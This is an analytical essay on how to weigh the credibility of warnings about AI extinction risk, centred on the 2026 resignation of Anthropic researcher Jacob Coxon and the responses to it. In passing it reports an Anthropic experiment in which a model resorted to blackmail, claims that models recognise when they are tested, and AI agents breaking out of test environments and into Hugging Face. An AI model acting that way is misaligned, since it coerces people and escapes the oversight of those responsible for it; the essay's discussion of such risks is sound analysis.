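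Jordan discounts warnings from young employees of AI companies. He says that many are not really engineers, and that they discuss grand ideas with one another as people did in Parisian cafés in the 1920s. Opinions can spread this way, but Jordan also says that researchers do not share the fear, and the survey of 1,580 published researchers contradicts him. Hinton and Bengio, who do share it, are senior researchers.

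AI safety organisations have financial interests too. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such funding, $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies listing their shares. An AI safety group therefore has a financial reason to say that the danger is serious, but also to hope that the companies it criticises become more valuable.

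### Speaking against one's interest

People are right to pay attention when a speaker loses something by making a statement. How much the loss adds to the statement's value as evidence depends on which statements the threat of that loss prevents. The first two rows below cover the witnesses described above, and the others cover a witness whose employer punishes warnings.

| Witness | Warns if danger is serious | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a warning, starting from 5% |
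|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.3% |
| Punishment stops half of all warnings | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Punishment stops a quarter of correct warnings and three-quarters of false ones | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 24% |

In the third row, the punishment makes warnings rarer but no more reliable. A warning that requires a personal sacrifice is stronger evidence than one that requires none only if people are more willing to make the sacrifice when they have good grounds for the warning, as in the last row.

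When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. His sacrifice does not show whether 80% is a better estimate than 10%, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The cost can also be smaller than it looks. Jordan says young employees who resign claim to be giving up money when they already have their stock options. Alexander, however, thinks Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions.

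It is harder to tell whether a chief executive's warning helps or hurts the company. It may frighten customers and invite regulation, but Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, so talking about danger also reminds people why the company is different.

Reassurance can also go against the speaker's interest. Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments about AI risk while working at an institute known for studying such dangers. Bengio's case is less clear. In January 2026 he told the journalist Sharon Goldman that he was optimistic about a remedy being developed by LawZero, the organisation he leads. His position gives him a reason to say both that the danger is serious and that the remedy could work.

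### LeCun's interview of October 2026

In the interview Forlini published on 1 October 2026, LeCun discussed computer security, then effective altruism, then other people's mental health, and he has more authority on some of these subjects than on others.

On security, LeCun called the recent incidents with AI agents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of the subject. Security specialists can check this regardless of his commercial interests. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made much the same complaint that week, but gave it as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". Both may be right about the laboratories. A preventable failure is reassuring only if engineers will prevent the next one, which is less likely if their employers don't understand basic security. LeCun's observation therefore supports the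 researcher's worry at least as much as it supports LeCun's own lack of alarm.

He then said that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, which he called "super toxic". He pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He thinks Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy but is "totally into it". Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold diverse views.

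Several of Anthropic's founders have attended effective altruist events, and two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company. It is reasonable to give less weight to agreement among Amodei, Karnofsky and researchers whom Open Philanthropy has funded than to agreement among the same number of independent experts. But calling a movement "toxic" is a judgment about its behavior and has no bearing on whether engineers can control a superintelligence. Having an agenda also proves little, since anyone convinced of a grave danger will want people to act on it, and LeCun, who wants people to stop talking about the danger, has an agenda too.

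The remarks about mental health are the weakest part of the interview. LeCun said that effective altruists in AI laboratories suffer from "paranoia", which leads them to make poor decisions, and he called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". Some of the distress is real, and the *Financial Times* had reported that staff at the British government's AI Security Institute and at three leading companies had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. But people who believe this would be distressed whether or not they were right, so their distress is almost no evidence either way. Calling Amodei deluded about extinction also assumes that the danger is not real, which is the question in dispute.

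LeCun's claim about poor decisions deserves more weight, because people can examine the decisions. Even Alexander describes Amodei at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and always insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This supports LeCun's claim, though the precaution only delayed the full release by nine months.

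LeCun also called Amodei's and Altman's warnings that AI could kill everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, the two executives are speaking against their companies' interests, which is a reason to think they are sincere. In May he had advised people not to listen to executives because they profit from making their products seem powerful. He could reconcile the two remarks by saying that forecasts of job losses attract customers and forecasts of extinction repel them. But then he could no longer dismiss the extinction warnings as marketing, and he would have to show that Amodei is wrong.

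### Paying people to talk about AI risk

Much of what the public hears about extinction from AI comes from professional video makers, and campaigners have begun to pay them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views since the start of 2025, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode of the science series SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, defends the payments by saying the public knows too little about the danger and gets much of its information from such creators.

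A Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend $10 million on journalism about AI (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). On the other side, the nonprofit Build American AI funds a campaign that spreads favourable messages about AI and fears about China. Build American AI is linked to a super PAC financed by executives at OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

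In September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who assesses scientific claims on YouTube, told her viewers that she had been offered money to make content on AI risk. The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026), in *Everybody Who Isn’t “Viewers Like You”*, attributes the offer to effective altruists and thinks they chose the wrong person. Hossenfelder's viewers want her own verdict on an idea, and a grant from people hoping for a particular verdict would undermine it. But 4gravitons defends making the same offer to other YouTubers. Foundations and companies have long paid for children's educational television, and nobody minds, because its makers teach things that are already known.

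The distinction between teaching and campaigning is sound, but it is hard to apply to extinction from AI. A grant to teach the alphabet cannot bias anyone's view of which letters exist, but experts disagree about the risk of extinction, so a video that presents one side as settled is closer to campaigning than to teaching. A grant would be easier to defend if it paid for a video on how developers train AI systems, or for one that included the best objections.

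Creators who take a sponsor's money do not always share its opinion. Hank Green, whose SciShow carried ControlAI's sponsored episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". This is some evidence that the payment did not change his view. But a creator who explains a sponsor's argument does not add independent evidence of the danger.

Refusing sponsors does not remove every financial interest, because creators also need an audience. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had little success with one about Anthropic's experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail. He found another detail in Anthropic's paper, replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in his title, and the video reached 10 million views.

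## The dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

In September 2026, seven posts on X by Jacob Coxon drew a far larger audience than any of these videos. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics and worked on pretraining, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Much of the argument that followed was about whether Coxon was worth listening to.

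### The posts and the response

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of readers was probably smaller, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times. The blogger paddo (2026) recorded in *I Agree With Jacob* that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew about 6 million views.

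Hubinger, the head of Alignment Science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years" and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

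Wired, Time, CNN and Fox News all interviewed Coxon within days of his resignation. Someone created a Wikipedia article about him the day after he resigned, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously.

Politicians from both American parties responded within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Coxon did not prompt all of this activity. According to the Wall Street Journal's interview with him, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the week before.

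Amodei joined the dispute on 12 September with an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He argued that even "an extra year or two" for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

### Three claims in one thread

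Coxon's posts and interviews contain three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What Coxon had to go on | Who else could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff believe AI could soon kill everyone | Three years of working with them | Their colleagues, and researchers who survey staff anonymously |
| The belief is true | Experience of training models | Specialists in all the fields that bear on extinction |
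| Companies and governments should slow AI down | Experience of competition between laboratories | Economists, lawyers, diplomats and voters |

Coxon was a direct witness to what his colleagues believed. Anyone else who had heard staff talk could have contradicted him, but several current employees of the laboratories confirmed what he wrote. Zeteo, an American news site, listed nine insiders, including Coxon, who had raised the alarm within 72 hours.

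A list like this cannot show how common the belief is. If the leading laboratories employed 10,000 technical staff and only 1% agreed with Coxon, a journalist would still have 100 names to choose from. A sceptical editor could compile a list just as long from LeCun, Ng, Marcus and others who reject the warnings. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and is sceptical about extinction, thinks many laboratory employees share Coxon's views but is not sure they are a majority.

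More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. The letter is better evidence of widespread concern than nine names. But someone could have signed it because they worried about cyberattacks, without believing that AI might kill everyone.

Much of what Coxon reported was already public. When the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting", he replied that people only had to look at what chief executives had said publicly. Amodei, for example, had given his 25% estimate a year earlier. Coxon's only new claim was that executives tone down their language for the press and "express fear privately". Marks's remark about senior employees supports this claim. Amodei's complaint in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks also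 supports it, if he meant that companies had played them down.

Coxon is a much less authoritative witness on whether the belief is true. Someone who works on pretraining can see how quickly models improve, which is one part of the extinction question. He also told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that models know when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Other researchers can check this observation. His forecast that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027 is a personal judgment, though people will be able to compare it with events fairly soon.

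Marks offered more of an argument. He wrote that developers cannot program an AI system to behave as they would like, and that their methods only nudge it towards better behaviour. He said their plan, insofar as they have one, is to make systems that can align their successors better than people can align today's systems. An alignment researcher who had never heard of Marks could assess whether this description is accurate and whether the plan is likely to work.

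People who agreed about the danger differed on what to do about it. Coxon suggested that addressing it might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing AI did not mean halting training or technical progress. As paddo points out, Coxon also objected to private companies making such decisions, while Amodei proposed that Anthropic set its own pace and let outside evaluators watch. Neither man's technical knowledge settles who should make these decisions.

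### How commentators moved between the claims

In a single post, Coxon reported what his colleagues building AI believe and then gave his own judgment that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".

Journalists then shortened what he had written. The headline of Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, turned his report of other people's belief into a prediction of his own. Axios wrote that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could destroy humans this decade". But Hubinger's figure was for the next ten years, up to 2036. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a chance over the first four of only

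1 − 0.9^0.4 ≈ 4%

Hubinger gave no year-by-year figures, so it is unclear whether he would accept this number. Even so, his agreement with Coxon does not commit him to a 10% chance of extinction by 2030.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport presented Marks's belief as a threat from Anthropic. Marks had stated that he was not writing on Anthropic's behalf, and warning of an accident is not threatening to cause one. Newport also claimed that the researchers had "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but he quoted only the opening of Marks's post. Marks went on to write that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

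Other critics wanted evidence of misconduct. Lorenz complained that Coxon gave no "actual proof and receipts", and the journalist Ian Krietzberg said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing secret. This is a fair objection to Coxon's statement that neither company was "acting responsibly". Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later. His accusation therefore rests on the view that joining the race is irresponsible in itself, and leaked emails could not prove or disprove that view.

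The demand for evidence is weaker against Coxon's report of what staff believe, because the staff confirmed it under their own names. Forlini also complained that Coxon did not say what anyone should do. The conservative site The Daily Wire found his "pitch" quite clear and said he wanted governments to regulate AI at home and internationally, and to slow it down. His posts and Fox interview support that reading, although he never set out a detailed policy.

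### Coxon's age, job and old posts

Critics pointed out that Coxon was young, had worked at Anthropic only briefly and did not specialise in safety. In his first post, he wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which could mislead readers about his experience because three years was the total for both jobs. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Other accounts circulated, including a start date in July and a stay of six weeks, but four months fits his statement that his shares would have vested two months later, since employees have to stay six months for their shares to vest.

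Coxon's four months at the company were a short time to learn how its leaders think. This would be a serious weakness if he were the only witness, but Hubinger and Marks know the company better and agreed with him. His lack of a background in alignment is more relevant to whether AI will kill everyone. Critics who stressed it found it harder to dismiss Hubinger, who works on alignment and gave a numerical estimate of the danger, which Coxon had not done.

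On 1 October, Landymore (2026), in *These Strongly Appear to Be the Old Tweets of That Anthropic Employee*, described posts from two older accounts that had used Coxon's X handle. Archived pages show the name "Jacob Coxon" on the first account in November 2021. The second account, from 2023, has a weaker link to him. In 2022 one account dismissed climate change with the words "nothing is happening, use your eyes", and called people who worried about it "beyond reason". Those posts predate the second account, so they came from the first.

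If Coxon wrote the posts, they are a reason to doubt his judgment of scientific warnings outside his field, including those about climate change. "Use your eyes" is a poor test for any danger that builds up slowly or has not yet arrived, and a sceptic could use the same words against his warning about AI. But the posts have no bearing on whether he accurately reported his colleagues' views four years later. Landymore also overstated the contrast by calling climate change a definite existential risk to "all life on the planet", which is not a conclusion of mainstream climate science.

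### The shares

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left before any of his shares vested. Even Forlini, who found his posts vague, thought that leaving before then showed he was serious. It is also good evidence against the theory that he was advertising Anthropic before its stock-market listing.

Coxon still has shares in OpenAI, as he told Axios. Amrith Ramkumar, who had interviewed him for the Wall Street Journal, therefore went too far when he said on the public television station TPT that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game". It is unclear which way the shares would bias Coxon, because they could rise if his warning made AI look powerful and would probably fall if it led to the temporary ban he suggested.

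He may also gain professionally. Gizmodo reports that he was considering a career in independent commentary on AI, or at an auditing or transparency organisation, and being famous for a warning would make either easier. But he could hardly have counted on that fame, since earlier resignations had attracted much less attention.

### The charge of coordination

Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day.

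Lambert suspects that Coxon had told AI safety groups of his plans and asked them to spread the word. He calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, and thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how many people the posts would reach. paddo points out that newspapers and their sources agree on publication times every day. Some critics also tried to trace money from safety fellowships to the people involved. paddo considers this claim weaker but says nobody has answered it.

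Planning the publicity for a statement does not make it less reliable. Coordination would matter if the people who backed Coxon had agreed to say something they did not believe, but no one has produced evidence that they did. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work for one company and have seen much of the same evidence, so their agreement adds less to the case for danger than three separate investigations would. Their statements are still independent enough as evidence of what each of them believes, because each knows his own opinion best.

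### Laboratory culture

Lambert defends Coxon's sincerity and criticises people who attacked him personally. But he writes that he and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly find that people at those companies, especially Anthropic, operate with a "religious energy". He says that living among such colleagues will distort anyone's understanding of technical progress.

If he is right, the objection makes Coxon's report of what staff believe more credible, because it explains why so many of them believe it, but it weakens the inference that they are correct. Self-selection also weakens that inference, and Coxon himself had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

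Lambert's evidence comes from conversations he and his friends have had, so outsiders can't measure it. He also concedes that many insiders bet on AI early and "have been right again and again" about its capabilities. A distorted culture that kept producing good forecasts would be unusual, though he is right that people who predicted capabilities well may not predict what comes next as well.

Colleagues who encourage each other to fear extinction may also encourage each other to fear losing the race, and only the second fear gives them a reason to build faster. Coxon told Axios that he had sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

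### The technical rebuttals

Lambert and Newport both argued about the technology as well as the witnesses. Lambert disputes the case for recursive self-improvement, which he summarises as the argument that AI will improve itself in every relevant area because it is progressing quickly, researchers increasingly depend on AI tools, and those tools are already superhuman at some work, such as mathematics. He thinks this argument underrates how much the process depends on people, who still have to build models and decide how organisations use their resources. He also thinks it assumes that a system with superhuman mathematics will acquire intuition and creativity. He calls his alternative "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up research but each round of help brings less than enthusiasts expect.

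Researchers can test this disagreement by measuring how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next. If the gains kept growing while people did less and less of the work, Lambert's view would become hard to defend. His argument about self-improvement deserves attention because he knows a great deal about training models. But it does not by itself establish his much broader judgment that the chance of complete extinction is so low that it "isn't worth discussing".

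A reader commented under Lambert's essay that the July break-in at Hugging Face was a loss of control that involved no recursive self-improvement. Lambert thinks the agents were pursuing the task they had been given in a way nobody had foreseen. The reader answered that this is no comfort, because somebody will eventually give a powerful system a badly worded or malicious instruction. Hinton and LeCun disagreed about the same event in much the same way.

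Newport's rebuttal is narrower. An AI agent, he explains, is an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer and then asks again. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. He argues that Hubinger's fear is really about agents with four further features:

- access to hacking tools
- a language model without its usual safeguards
- few or no limits on the actions the program will carry out
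- long periods of work without human supervision

Newport proposes that companies stop building agents like this. His description is useful because it replaces a vague fear of AI with design choices that a regulator could inspect. But Hubinger wrote about superintelligence, not only the agents of that summer, and the question is whether companies will keep making systems more independent. Newport says they could stop with "essentially zero impact" on projected revenue. He gives no figures for this, and if it were true, the companies' behaviour would be hard to explain. He suggests that a quasi-religious ideology drives them, but admits he is guessing.

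Newport does not believe that language-model agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks they could still do enormous damage, so he wants Congress to consider acting. Although he disagrees with Coxon about extinction, he agrees that the companies are behaving recklessly, so classing him simply as a believer or a sceptic would be misleading.

### Trump and the word "hoax"

On 14 September President Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he also called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

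Calling the warnings a hoax implies that the people giving them know they are false. The evidence against Trump is stronger on this point than on any other in dispute. Coxon gave up shares, Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, and staff backed Coxon in public at some risk to their careers. They may all be mistaken, but these actions suggest that they believe what they say.

Trump's comparison with climate change also weakens his argument. Walker (2026), in *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears*, responded that the climate crisis has already killed millions of people. Several independent lines of measurement show that people are warming the planet, so anyone who accepts them will conclude that Trump was wrong to dismiss climate warnings. That is a reason to give little weight to his dismissal of AI warnings, though it does not make those warnings true. If the old posts are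 Coxon's, he had dismissed climate science in much the same way as Trump.

### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" in a 1983 article, *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. It refers to efforts to define who may speak for a science. Philosophers had long looked for the property that makes something scientific. Gieryn studied how scientists use the distinction between science and non-science, and found that they draw it differently depending on what they need.

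Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and relied on experiment when his rivals were clergymen, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when they were engineers. Gieryn identified three ways scientists use boundary-work, which are to extend their authority into new areas, to exclude rivals as amateurs or pseudoscientists, and to protect themselves from outside control by placing the blame for harm elsewhere.

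If boundary-work explains the reaction to Coxon, people should have demanded different qualifications depending on the conclusion they wanted, and to some extent they did. Axios treated work inside a laboratory as a reason to listen, since insiders see models that the public has not seen, while Lambert treated it as a reason for doubt. Newport counted himself among computer scientists "without formal connections to Silicon Valley", treating distance from the laboratories as a credential. Supporters also drew boundaries. Zeteo called its nine insiders "top AI researchers and executives", although it described several of them only as technical staff.

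But these were different people, and they could honestly disagree about whether insiders' knowledge outweighs the pressure they face. To show that someone was changing who counts as an expert to suit a conclusion, one would need to show the same person applying two standards, as Gieryn did with Tyndall.

Gieryn's third use fits part of Marks's post. Marks wrote that developers continue despite the danger partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise take the lead, which places some of the blame outside the company. However, scientists who protect their autonomy usually resist outside control, and Marks had signed a letter asking the government for help in slowing down. He also named commercial incentives as a reason developers continue.

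Much of the dispute was not boundary-work. The arguments about shares and coordination concerned Coxon's honesty, and the strength of Lambert's case against recursive self-improvement did not depend on who was allowed to speak. Trump was not defending the boundary of any science. The concept also does not show whether a boundary is in the right place. Gieryn also described how Edinburgh's academics excluded phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. The academics had their own positions to protect, but they were right to reject phrenology.

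### The comparison with Hinton

Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 helps separate objections to Coxon from objections to his message. Hinton was in his seventies and had won the Turing Award, so critics could not plausibly call him inexperienced. He too told his story to a leading newspaper, the New York Times, which suggests that a planned announcement is not suspicious.

The objections about age, tenure and old posts do not apply to Hinton. The objection about specialism still does, in a different form. Critics said Coxon worked on pretraining instead of alignment, while Ball objects that Hinton's Nobel Prize does not make him an authority on extinction. The objections that no data support the estimates, and that engineers will keep AI under control, apply to both men. These deserve most of a reader's time, because citing Hinton instead of Coxon does not answer them.

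The two resignations were three years apart, and AI changed a good deal in that time, so differences in the response may have had little to do with seniority. A better comparison is the response to Hinton in the week Coxon resigned, when he told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Although Hinton's standing was as high as ever, critics such as Huang still objected to the number.

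Coxon's resignation drew a larger audience than several earlier protests by more distinguished people. Lichtenberg counts it as at least the fifth prominent departure or joint statement over safety since 2023, and attributes much of the difference in attention to timing. In 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and most coverage of AI expressed astonishment. By September 2026, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Coxon also attributed his success to timing, but pointed to the fact that AI agents had recently escaped from their test environments.

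### Whom the public trusts

Polls about data centres show that people were ready to hear bad news about AI, but they do not show whom people believe. In August 2026, Amodei acknowledged a crisis of trust and said people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

The Pew Research Center found signs of this earlier, in a 2024 survey of about 5,400 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts, published in April 2025. More than half of each group had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, but 56% of the experts and only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Distrust of companies could make people discount a warning from Anthropic's staff as marketing, or make them more likely to believe that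 the companies are reckless. Pew's questions do not distinguish between these reactions.

Public disagreement among experts may reduce trust further. In a 2020 review of experiments on how people respond to scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of conflict between scientists tended to have negative effects on audiences, while numerical ranges and probabilities usually did no harm. Those experiments mostly concerned subjects on which there is more data than on extinction from AI. Axios suggests that people inside a laboratory can use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but that people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe. A passenger would assume that Boeing had measured the risk, but Hubinger had not measured the risk he was estimating.

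The size of Coxon's audience doesn't show how credible he is. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one. In an information cascade, people endorse a view because many others already have, so each new endorsement adds little evidence.

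The staff who supported Coxon may already have held the views they expressed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called their replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already believed once others have made it safer to do so. Such replies are good evidence of what staff think, unlike copied opinions. Marks had signed the July letter about six weeks before Coxon resigned, so his wish to slow AI down, at least, did not come from a viral post.
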